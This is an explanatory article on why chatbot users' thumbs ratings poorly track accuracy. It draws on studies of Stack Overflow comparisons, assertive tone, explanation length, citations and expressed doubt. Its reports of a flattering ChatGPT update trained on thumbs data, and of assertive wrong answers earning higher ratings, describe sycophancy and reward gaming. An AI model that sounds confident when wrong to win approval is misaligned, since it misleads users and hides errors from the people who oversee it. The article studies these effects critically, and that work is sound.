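# User ratings of confidently wrong chatbot answers and errors users never notice

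## What does a thumbs rating record?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. All three run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text, and their answers read fluently whether or not they are right. Chatbots commonly show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. Pressing either one gives a thumbs rating, which is one user's optional verdict on one answer.

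A thumbs rating goes to the company that runs the chatbot, and the next person who asks the same question never sees it. Staff mostly look at ratings in aggregate. A team may put the daily share of thumbs-downs on a dashboard and watch for a jump after a change to the model, its prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or the software that serves it. They do this partly to catch accuracy regressions, in which the share of wrong answers rises after such a change.

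Ratings also help companies decide which version of a model to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the two groups' behaviour or ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. A small number of users try the candidate model, and staff look at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

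Finally, developers can use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a score called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs data when training the flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar scheme that uses a heart emoji instead of a thumb. Its developers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which are sensible criteria for a product team but do not include accuracy.

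### From a wrong answer to a thumbs-down

Before an error can show up as a thumbs-down, the answer has to be wrong, the user has to notice, she has to bother to rate it, and the rating has to be negative. As a formula:

thumbs-downs from noticed errors = wrong answers × n × (share of noticed errors that users rate) × (share of those ratings that are negative)

Here n is the noticing rate, the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong before they rate or leave. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any of them keeps the result low, and if n is zero, the result is zero however often users rate answers.

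In an invented example, a self-employed designer in the United States asks a chatbot in early June when her second quarterly tax payment is due. The correct date is June 15, but the chatbot gives July 15. That is a natural guess because the calendar quarter ends on June 30 and the first payment was due on April 15. The answer is tidy and includes a useful tip about paying online.

The designer most likely doesn't notice the error, so it doesn't affect any rating she gives. She asked because she did not know the date, and nothing on her screen contradicts the one she got. To catch the mistake, she would have to remember last year's date, open the tax agency's website or ask an accountant. If she does none of these, the error is unnoticed, meaning that the user has not recognised it by the time she could rate the answer. She may well find out when a penalty turns up on next spring's tax return,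 but by then the chat will be ten months old and the company will probably have replaced the model.

How often people say they check chatbot answers depends a good deal on how the question is asked. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said that they never verify answers, and only 14 said that they always do. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said that they always verify factual content and 51.6% that they always verify numbers, but the question asked which kinds of output they always verify, which implied that there were some. Neither survey measured how often people notice errors, since people can check an answer and still miss the error, and can misremember how often they check.

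Chat logs don't depend on users' memories. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This figure is probably a poor guide to the designer's case. It counts "Are you sure?" as checking, although that sends the question back to the system that produced the claim. The sample also leaves out every answer that got no reply, such as when someone reads a date, believes it and closes the window. However, the logs also miss people who looked the date up elsewhere.

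Suppose the designer does look it up. She now has the right date, and clicking the thumbs-down would not help her any further. *UXBench* (2026) notes that explicit ratings are very sparse because like and dislike buttons contribute almost nothing to the user's task. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found the same lack of motivation among users of a coding assistant inside Google, who rated about 0.6% of turns. Users who were annoyed tended to express that in their next message instead, and about 7% of turns had negative wording.

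If the designer complains in words ("isn't it June 15?"), her eventual rating could be positive or negative. The chatbot may apologise and give the right date, and she may then thank it and press the thumbs-up. The company's records would then hold one positive rating for this conversation and no negative one. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in public use, describes users who skip the thumbs-up on early clarifying questions and press it at the end of the conversation, where thanks and goodbyes are common.

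A user who never noticed the error may still press the thumbs-up because the answer was clear and included a helpful tip. The wrong answer then raises the score. A correct answer can lower the score if the user dislikes it, as someone hoping for another month may dislike being told June 15. Nam and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for any evaluation based on feedback, because a user can be frustrated by a correct response he does not understand or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

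So when OpenAI writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", the remark can be perfectly true and still be of limited help here. It is about how often a thumbs-down comes with a problem. Someone looking for an accuracy regression needs to know how often a wrong answer comes with a thumbs-down, and that share can be tiny even if every single thumbs-down is deserved. (The "something" can also be a refusal or an irritating tone.)

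### Why the person who asked is often unable to judge

The economist Phillip Nelson studied this problem in 1970, sorting the qualities of products by when a buyer can judge them. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) again called qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, search qualities, and those she can judge only after buying, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, experience qualities.

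Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extended Nelson's scheme with credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. Repairs are the standard example. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a car owner can observe whether a repair fixed the fault, but if it did, he cannot tell whether the car needed a new engine or only a small adjustment.

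A chatbot's answer has qualities of all these kinds. The designer can see at a glance whether the answer is short and in her language. She can find out whether the tip about online payment works by trying it. The date is a credence quality for her, because she can plan her month around it without learning whether it is right.

Nelson argued that buyers control experience qualities, the ones they discover by using a product, mainly by choosing whether to buy the brand again. A thumbs rating gives chatbot users similar control over single answers. Companies can learn from ratings what people found out by using an answer, which is valuable for many purposes. But a user who can't tell that a date is wrong has no reason to rate the answer lower than a correct one, just as a customer who can't tell that a repair was unnecessary has no reason to change garages.

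Whether accuracy is a credence quality depends on who is asking and when. An accountant would see the problem with July 15 immediately, and a programmer who pastes in code that crashes learns of the error within seconds. Dulleck and Kerschbamer similarly note that patients with a medical education may be able to judge a proposed treatment for themselves. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to undergo one of seven major operations. The designer's date becomes an experience quality when the penalty arrives, but that is too late to affect the rating.

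Like a garage's customer, a chatbot's user may be unable to judge the quality of what they received. But most of the literature on credence goods is about fraud, where the expert knows the truth and profits from hiding it, and a chatbot can make errors without any such motive.

A chatbot can help users check an answer by linking to its source, but links were rare in the conversations that Biswas and Lin examined. Language that invoked research, experts or some other outside authority appeared in 31.9% of responses, and a written web address in 1.33%. The software that detected these appeals to authority made mistakes, but even after a rough correction for false positives, responses containing them outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1. A link helps only users who open it and understand what they find.

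The best direct evidence that accuracy behaves like a credence quality comes from an experiment by Warren and colleagues. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot giving either a correct or an incorrect answer about plant care, a physics exercise or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The errors were large. One answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily when the correct figure was 100 mg. Participants viewed the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63.

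The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. Before this, trust in the chatbot differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between people who had seen a correct answer and people who had seen an incorrect one. Afterwards, it differed by 1.9 standard deviations. So participants cared a great deal about accuracy but mostly could not tell whether an answer was correct. The setting was artificial, though, because the questions were other people's and the answers did not affect the participants. Someone about to take the tablets might check the answer more carefully.

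### Preference, perceived accuracy, detection and live ratings

Warren and colleagues measured people's beliefs about an answer's accuracy, which differ from thumbs ratings. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating several measurements as one.

In a preference test, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The result only compares the answers with each other, so if both give the wrong tax date, one still wins, perhaps because its layout is nicer. A preference can reflect accuracy when the judge knows the subject, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it will.

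Asking people how accurate an answer seems at least directs their attention to accuracy. But it measures only what they believe, and they can rate correct and incorrect answers almost the same, as with the scores of 3.78 and 3.63.

To measure whether users detect errors, researchers need questions with known answers and a way to tell whether participants caught the mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants used ChatGPT on three tasks that had correct answers, thought aloud as they worked, and then gave their final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. Comparing the final answers with the correct ones reveals overreliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, regardless of whether participants enjoyed using the chatbot.

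Ratings in a live product differ from those collected in experiments. Nobody asks users to rate a specific quality, so a thumb can reflect accuracy, tone, speed or relief at having finished. Users choose whether to rate, whereas in an experiment every participant does. They also ask the chatbot their own questions for their own reasons, and no researcher is waiting for their rating.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a small study in which a model for predicting thumbs-ups and a model of people's preferences ranked successive versions of the chatbot similarly. This is some reason to think that preferences and thumbs ratings move together, at least in a product built for engaging conversation. The agreement is not evidence that either one follows accuracy, because both measures could miss the same errors.

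Experiments on preference, perceived accuracy and detection therefore apply to live thumbs ratings only by inference, and it is not obvious whether they overstate or understate how much ordinary users notice. Participants who have just been asked how accurate an answer is, or told that the task has a correct answer, are more alert to errors than the designer with her tax question. This should make experiments overstate what users notice. But the designer knows her own affairs, has money at stake and may have last year's payment slip to check, while a stranger looking at a screenshot has none of these advantages. Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of question.

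## What did the comparison of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers find?

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The person who asked can mark one reply as the accepted answer, usually because it solved the problem. Questions with an accepted answer are useful for testing a chatbot because they give researchers a human answer to compare against, and researchers with enough patience can establish whether a programming answer is right.

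*Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow. The paper was presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2024 and attracted press coverage, and people still cite it as evidence that users fall for confident wrong answers. It tested the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date. The part about users is less dated, but it is smaller and messier than retellings suggest.

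### The errors in ChatGPT's answers

The researchers picked 517 Stack Overflow questions, split about evenly between conceptual questions, how-to questions and requests for help with debugging (finding the fault in a program). About a third came from the most viewed tenth of the site's questions and another third from the least viewed tenth, and roughly half were posted after ChatGPT's release. The researchers pasted each question into ChatGPT, kept its first answer and labelled that answer sentence by sentence, which took about 216 hours. They identified errors by checking the answer against the accepted Stack Overflow answer, documentation and tutorials.

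The researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% verbose. (The printed counts, 248 correct and 259 incorrect, add up to 507 rather than 517, so 259 may be a misprint for 269.) An answer counted as incorrect whether a few lines or most of it was wrong, so the 52% doesn't mean that half of the answers were useless. ChatGPT did worse where it had probably seen less text on the subject. It made errors on 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed, and on 47% of questions from before its release and 58% of newer ones.

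Kabir and colleagues sorted the errors into four classes, and one answer could contain errors from several. Conceptual errors, where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers. For example, one user wanted to know how to use the keywords that make parts of a program public or private, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of hiding data. Factual errors, such as an invented link or a false claim that a function solves a problem, appeared in 36%. Code that did not work or gave the wrong output appeared in 28%, and misused terms in 12%.

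Of the code errors, 48% involved faulty logic, 39% involved wrong use of libraries or functions, including some that do not exist, and 11% involved incomplete code. Only 2% involved syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language. A programmer would learn of these soonest, because a computer usually rejects code with a syntax error before running it, whereas code with faulty logic can run normally and give a wrong result.

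One example in the paper shows how reasonable a wrong answer could look. A beginner had written a C++ program that stores numbers in ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. The program should have quit when someone typed a slot number outside that range, but it crashed instead. ChatGPT blamed the test for quitting and said the program should quit only if the slot number was below 0 *and* at least 10. No number is both, so with this change the program would never quit. ChatGPT's answer ended by noting that the condition was impossible. The actual fault was in an earlier test, which let a slot number through if it was at least 0 *or* below 10, which is true of every number. The accepted Stack Overflow answer explained this in a few sentences.

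The researchers also used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, to compare the language of human and ChatGPT answers from a separate sample of 2,000 questions. ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher on confident, influential language, and had 54% less informal language and 10% fewer tentative words like "perhaps". But words of outright certainty, such as "always", were no more common in ChatGPT's answers than in the human ones. ChatGPT's answers may therefore have sounded certain more because they expressed less doubt than because they used more words of certainty. Only an experiment could show whether this is why readers believed them.

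### What the twelve programmers did

For the user study, the researchers recruited 12 participants by word of mouth. Eleven were students and one was a software engineer. Eight described themselves as proficient programmers, three as competent and one as a beginner.

The study used eight of the 517 questions, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three it had answered correctly. Each survey page showed a question with the accepted human answer and ChatGPT's answer, unlabelled, in random order and in matching fonts. Participants rated each answer's correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness on a five-point scale. They then chose the answer they preferred, guessed which one a machine had written, and picked out the incorrect one, with "none" as an option. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, which gave 56 rated pairs. The researchers encouraged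 them to look things up, though not on Stack Overflow or ChatGPT, and interviewed them afterwards.

Participants failed to identify the incorrect answer 39.34% of the time. They still preferred the Stack Overflow answer 65.18% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.82%. They rated the Stack Overflow answers higher for correctness, with an average of 4.41 against ChatGPT's 3.21, and also found them more concise and more useful. Only for comprehensiveness were the ratings about the same, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.89 for Stack Overflow.

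Programmers in the study preferred the human answers to ChatGPT's overall. Some of the confusion about this started with the paper. The abstract of the 2023 preprint says participants preferred ChatGPT 39.34% of the time, but in the results that number is the share of errors they missed. ITPro repeated it as a preference in *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions more than 50% of the time*. Tech Monitor reported that 34% of users prefer ChatGPT's answers, which is close to the right number, but it is a share of choices rather than users, and the same person could choose the human answer on one page and ChatGPT's on the next. The OECD's *Purdue Study* (2024), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes the result as about a third of developers trusting the answers. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025), a review of the chatbot's error rates, says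 participants often rated incorrect answers as high-quality, which is a stronger claim than an average of 3.21 can support.

Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a reason for preferring an answer. Seven said they missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and its solutions thorough and readable, and six cited their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors, but with 12 people they could have detected only a strong one. Of the six who mentioned language, two liked Stack Overflow's casual manner and four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured prose. "It feels like it's trying to teach me something", one participant said.

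People explaining their own mistakes after the fact may be guessing, so I would treat these reasons as hypotheses about what misled them.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27% were wrong, but this is weak evidence that participants favored wrong answers. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants had chosen at random, about 62% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. The simplest fraction that gives 77.27% is 17 out of 22. Random choice would give about 14 wrong answers out of 22 on average, and 17 or more about one time in nine.

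Even the 62% is uncertain. Everyone saw the questions in the same order and had time for only about five, so the early questions probably got more ratings than the late ones. If everyone had rated just the first five, ChatGPT's answer could have been wrong in anything from 40% to 100% of the pairs, depending on which questions came first.

It still seems reasonable to draw the weaker conclusion that participants could not reliably spot errors. If they could, they would have chosen ChatGPT mostly on the questions it got right, and wrong answers would have made up much less than 62% of their ChatGPT choices, but there is no sign of this.

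Participants missed 39.34% of errors, which fits 24 out of 61. For a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27% to 53%. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the 61 judgements as independent. Only 12 people made them, and someone who checks carefully on one question probably checks carefully on the next.

It is also unclear what the 61 would be a count of, since there were only 56 pairs and ChatGPT's answer was wrong in perhaps 35 of them. The preference figure has a similar problem, because 34.82% of 56 is 19.5. It does match 39 out of 112, twice the number of pairs, so the researchers may have counted answers instead of pairs, or split undecided votes in half. But neither 39 nor 19.5 preferences can produce 77.27%. These mismatches may only reflect careless record-keeping, but the decimals are not reliable. Roughly, participants missed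 between a quarter and a half of the errors and chose the human answer about twice as often as ChatGPT's.

### From a survey page to a thumb

If participants recognised about 61% of the wrong answers, their noticing rate n was about 0.6. Users of a live chatbot may well notice fewer. Four of the 12 participants said they looked for errors by comparing the two answers, but a ChatGPT user normally has only one. Seven said they searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation, as the researchers had encouraged them to do. The survey also asked directly which answer was incorrect. On the other hand, the questions were other people's, so participants had no failing program of their own on which to try ChatGPT's fix, as a live user might.

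The programmers' average ratings were 4.41 for human answers and 3.21 for ChatGPT's, a much larger gap than the 0.15 points between correct and incorrect answers in the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because ChatGPT's average mixes its correct and incorrect answers. Some of the programmers' gap may also reflect distrust of ChatGPT, since participants correctly guessed which answer came from the machine 80.75% of the time, despite the matching fonts.

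Participants in the study did not give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it provides no evidence on whether a programmer who notices an error would bother to rate the answer. Some participants who chose the human answer might also have given ChatGPT's a thumbs-up, since its average score of 3.21 is slightly above the middle of the scale.

### Later studies and newer models

A second study, *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite preference. Its first author is a different Kabir. Thirty Java developers each compared ten pairs of answers, again without knowing the source, and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 comparisons (68%).

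The most likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT's answers were better this time. The questions came from Stack Overflow discussions that published software projects had cited. The researchers compared the answers to all 130 questions themselves and found none fundamentally wrong. The Purdue University study used a set of questions that ChatGPT got wrong more often than right. Programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers about two to one when those answers were mostly right, and the human answers about two to one when ChatGPT's were mostly wrong. This suggests that accuracy affected their choices. The studies also differed in other ways, including the programming languages and the standard for calling an answer wrong.

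In the Virginia Tech study, however, preference was only weakly related to judged correctness. Preferring ChatGPT's answer had a correlation of 0.70 with finding it more readable and 0.73 with finding it more informative, but only 0.26 with judging it correct. Correlations run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Kabir and colleagues point out that this may be because most of the answers were correct, which left correctness little room to influence the choice. Similarly, when a company compares two versions of a chatbot that are both usually right, users might mostly choose the more readable one, even if it makes somewhat more errors.

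To check whether a newer model would do better, the Purdue researchers took 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly and gave them to GPT-4, which got six right and 15 wrong. If GPT-4 also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 had, its error rate on the full set would be about 37%. That is a rough estimate based on 21 questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model too.

*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication with recent models, found that readers in at least one field still like how chatbot answers read, even when they find them too long. One of GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5 answered each of 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design digital circuits. Nineteen engineers then compared the models' answers with the accepted human ones. They judged 69.1% of the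 models' answers verbose, against 5.8% of the human ones, but found the model's answer more readable on 58.3% of the questions and the human answer on only 35.1%.

The study is less informative about accuracy. The model's answer did not fully cover the accepted one in 49.0% of cases, but Hu and colleagues warn against treating this as an error rate, because the accepted answer may not be the only good one. They did not ask the engineers whether the answers were correct. They also labelled each answer as human or machine, which both 2023 studies had avoided. Most questions had only one judge.

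Nobody seems to have used models from 2025 or 2026 to repeat the part of the Purdue study in which programmers try to pick out the wrong answer. The result is hard to predict. The Purdue participants mostly caught obvious errors and often missed those they could confirm only by running code or reading documentation. If newer models make fewer obvious errors, a larger share of the remaining ones will be hard to spot, and programmers could notice a smaller share of errors even as accuracy improves. But participants also asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code next to the answer, and a chatbot that offers both could make even subtle errors easier to catch.

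## Why do confident wrong answers get good ratings?

Users can give a wrong answer a good rating because they believe it, or because they notice the error and don't mind. In the formula for thumbs-downs, believing a wrong answer lowers n, the noticing rate, while not minding lowers the share of negative ratings among the errors that users notice and rate. The remedies also differ, because a link that makes an answer easy to check may help users who believed it but won't help those who knew it was wrong and didn't care.

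The Purdue programmers could only guess why they had missed errors. Other researchers have looked for causes more directly, mostly by changing an answer's tone or length and measuring how people's judgements changed.

### An assertive tone

People often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that he knows what he is talking about. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to judge hypothetical financial advisers and found that they tended to prefer the more confident one, even when his confidence was excessive. The habit is reasonable enough in daily life, since someone who knows the way to the station usually gives directions with less hesitation than someone who is guessing. It works less well with a chatbot, because a developer can change how certain its answers sound with one sentence of instructions.

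Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They wrote some answers under a hidden instruction to be authoritative and persuasive, and others under one to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then checked the answers for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

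| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three versions for accuracy in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, so a company that relied on their reports to pick the most accurate version would have picked the least accurate one.

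The percentages are rougher than they look. The researchers checked about 300 answers for factual errors, spread over five versions (the remaining two used simple or complex language), so each percentage probably rests on 50 or 60 answers. Chance could easily explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, but not the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The last column is also only a loose guide to n. The crowdworkers' figures combine several people's verdicts on each answer, so one person alone might notice more errors than the table suggests, or report errors that aren't there.

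Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language, which might also make a writer seem knowledgeable, had little effect on the crowdworkers, who reported factual errors in 4.4% of the answers in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language.

People may also form a general impression of an answer first and then judge its details to fit. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge the facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers. They may have done so because the answers made a bad impression, in which case a good impression could plausibly lead people to miss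 real errors.

A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how happy they would be to receive it, which is similar to a thumbs rating. These scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. The correlation alone can't show whether people like assertive answers or good answers sound assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence because they changed the tone deliberately. Telling a model to be assertive raised its scores slightly, and telling it to be cautious produced the lowest scores.

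Some cautious answers deserved their low scores. When Hosking and colleagues asked a model called Command 52B how to make sloe gin, the cautious version replied that it did not know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The version without a hidden instruction gave a cheerful and complete recipe. It called sloes "prune plums", which are a different fruit, but few people who need a recipe for sloe gin would know that.

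If people reward assertiveness, training models on their preferences could make the models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared Command 52B with Llama 2 13B, a smaller model that Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Command had learned from preference scores by a different method. At any given quality score, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Command 52B also had the highest average quality score of the five models, so an answer can evidently please people without sounding especially assertive.

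### Length and explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers. A bad argument in the explanation can help users spot a wrong answer, but only if they know enough to recognise that the argument is bad.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much explanations help. They gave 301 Americans 40 questions each. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

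The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Chatbots don't normally display these numbers. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of correct from incorrect answers, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so they missed most of the information about reliability contained in the models' confidence scores.

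In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The shortest version had no explanation and gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115. Participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

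The researchers assessed the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor was 25 for the increase in confidence from short to long explanations, and more than 100 for the increase from no explanation to a short one. Both effects are therefore probably real, but Bayes factors don't show how large they are.

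Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly, but this result is harder to apply to ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to asking a chatbot easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The comparison between long and short explanations avoids this problem because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

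*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* also found that crowdworkers gave longer answers higher overall scores, until the answers began to repeat themselves. In a controlled experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was inconsistent. This helps protect them from careless errors, but not from a wrong answer with a coherent explanation, such as a chatbot's claim that a tax payment is due two weeks after the quarter ends.

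### Citations

A citation can make an error easier to catch, but it can also make an answer look better researched than it is. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined four services that answered questions in prose with links to web pages. They asked each service 1,450 questions in February and March 2023 and paid 34 trained people to judge the answers. The judges rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed before they opened the links to see whether the pages supported it, so their usefulness ratings resemble those of a user who rates before checking.

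The answers averaged 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness. Yet on average across the four services, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Service | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
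| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Bing Chat had the most reliable citations and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least reliable citations and the highest rating. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of -0.96 between the two measures, which matches a correlation across just the four rows of this table. This is weaker evidence that people prefer badly sourced answers than its size suggests, because it describes services rather than individual answers and a fifth service could have changed it a great deal. The highest and lowest usefulness ratings also differed by less than 0.3 points.

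According to the researchers, services that copied from web pages had reliable citations because a copied sentence nearly always matches its source, but the copied sentences did not always address the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. A judge would be right to rate that answer less useful. Support from a cited page also doesn't make a sentence true, since the page can be wrong, and a sentence without a source can still be correct.

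The study shows that people can find an answer useful even when many of its citations fail to support it, and that they have to open the links to find out. It gives little reason to think that bad citations make people like an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants relied less on incorrect answers when those answers came with sources.

### The absence of doubt

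People trust an answer less when it expresses doubt. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each step up in stated certainty, for all three models and both kinds of question.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt on medical questions with 404 participants, some of whom could consult answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Warren and colleagues describe the study as showing that people's reactions depend heavily on how a model phrases its uncertainty.

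Expressions of doubt help users only if they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of such wording by keeping only the cases in which it happened to match the model's own confidence. In these cases, participants became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but they did not get more of the multiple-choice questions right. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

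A developer who cares about ratings therefore faces a tradeoff. Saying "I'm not sure" can stop a user from acting on a wrong answer, but she may give the chatbot a lower rating because she didn't get the answer she wanted. A confident wrong answer leaves her satisfied, at least for the moment.

### Preferring an answer known to be false

In the experiments described so far, people may have rated wrong answers highly because they believed them. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tried to rule this out in *Fool Me, Fool Me* by telling participants when an answer was false.

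In one experiment, 71 Americans each saw five pairs of ChatGPT responses to questions about recent events that the model could not have known about. One response in each pair admitted that ChatGPT might not know the answer, and the other confidently stated something false. Participants were told this before being asked to select the response they preferred. They chose the false one in 247 of 355 cases (69.6%).

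The researchers ran a second version with 80 new participants, which helps show whether the first group had simply not read the instructions. After each choice, the new participants judged whether a sentence in their chosen response was true or false, and had to wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. They still chose the false response 68.25% of the time. Those who chose it judged the sentence correctly in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so most of them apparently knew what they had picked.

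Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues treated each person's five choices as independent, which they probably weren't. In the second version, participants whose education ended with high school made only ten choices, which would be two people's, and nine of the ten were for the same kind of response. But even if everyone in the first version had made the same choice all five times, making the sample effectively 71 choices instead of 355, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the false response would run from about 59% to 80%, which is still a majority.

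Participants chose between a false statement and no information, so their choices don't show that people prefer falsehood to truth. They were paid 50 cents, had not asked the questions themselves, and risked nothing by picking the false statement. Some may have taken "prefer" to mean which response read better. In their comments, participants wrote that admitting ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT, and they rated accuracy as more important than confidence. The designer with the tax deadline, who could have to pay a penalty, would be unlikely to choose July 15 after reading that it was false.

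Another pair of experiments in the paper suggests that even a small cost can matter. Participants chose between an ordinary ChatGPT response and one that marked true sentences in bold and crossed out false ones. They preferred the ordinary response about 60% of the time, many of them because it looked neater. When a wrong judgement about a sentence would cost another group a 30-second wait, the figure fell to 51%. (The 60% is also less secure than the 69.6%, and would no longer be clearly above half if each person's choices counted as one.)

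The result probably applies best to answers that admit ignorance. People dislike getting no answer, and ordinary quality scores reflect this too. When Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score, refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A chatbot that replaced some of its wrong answers with "I don't know" would be more accurate but could get lower ratings.

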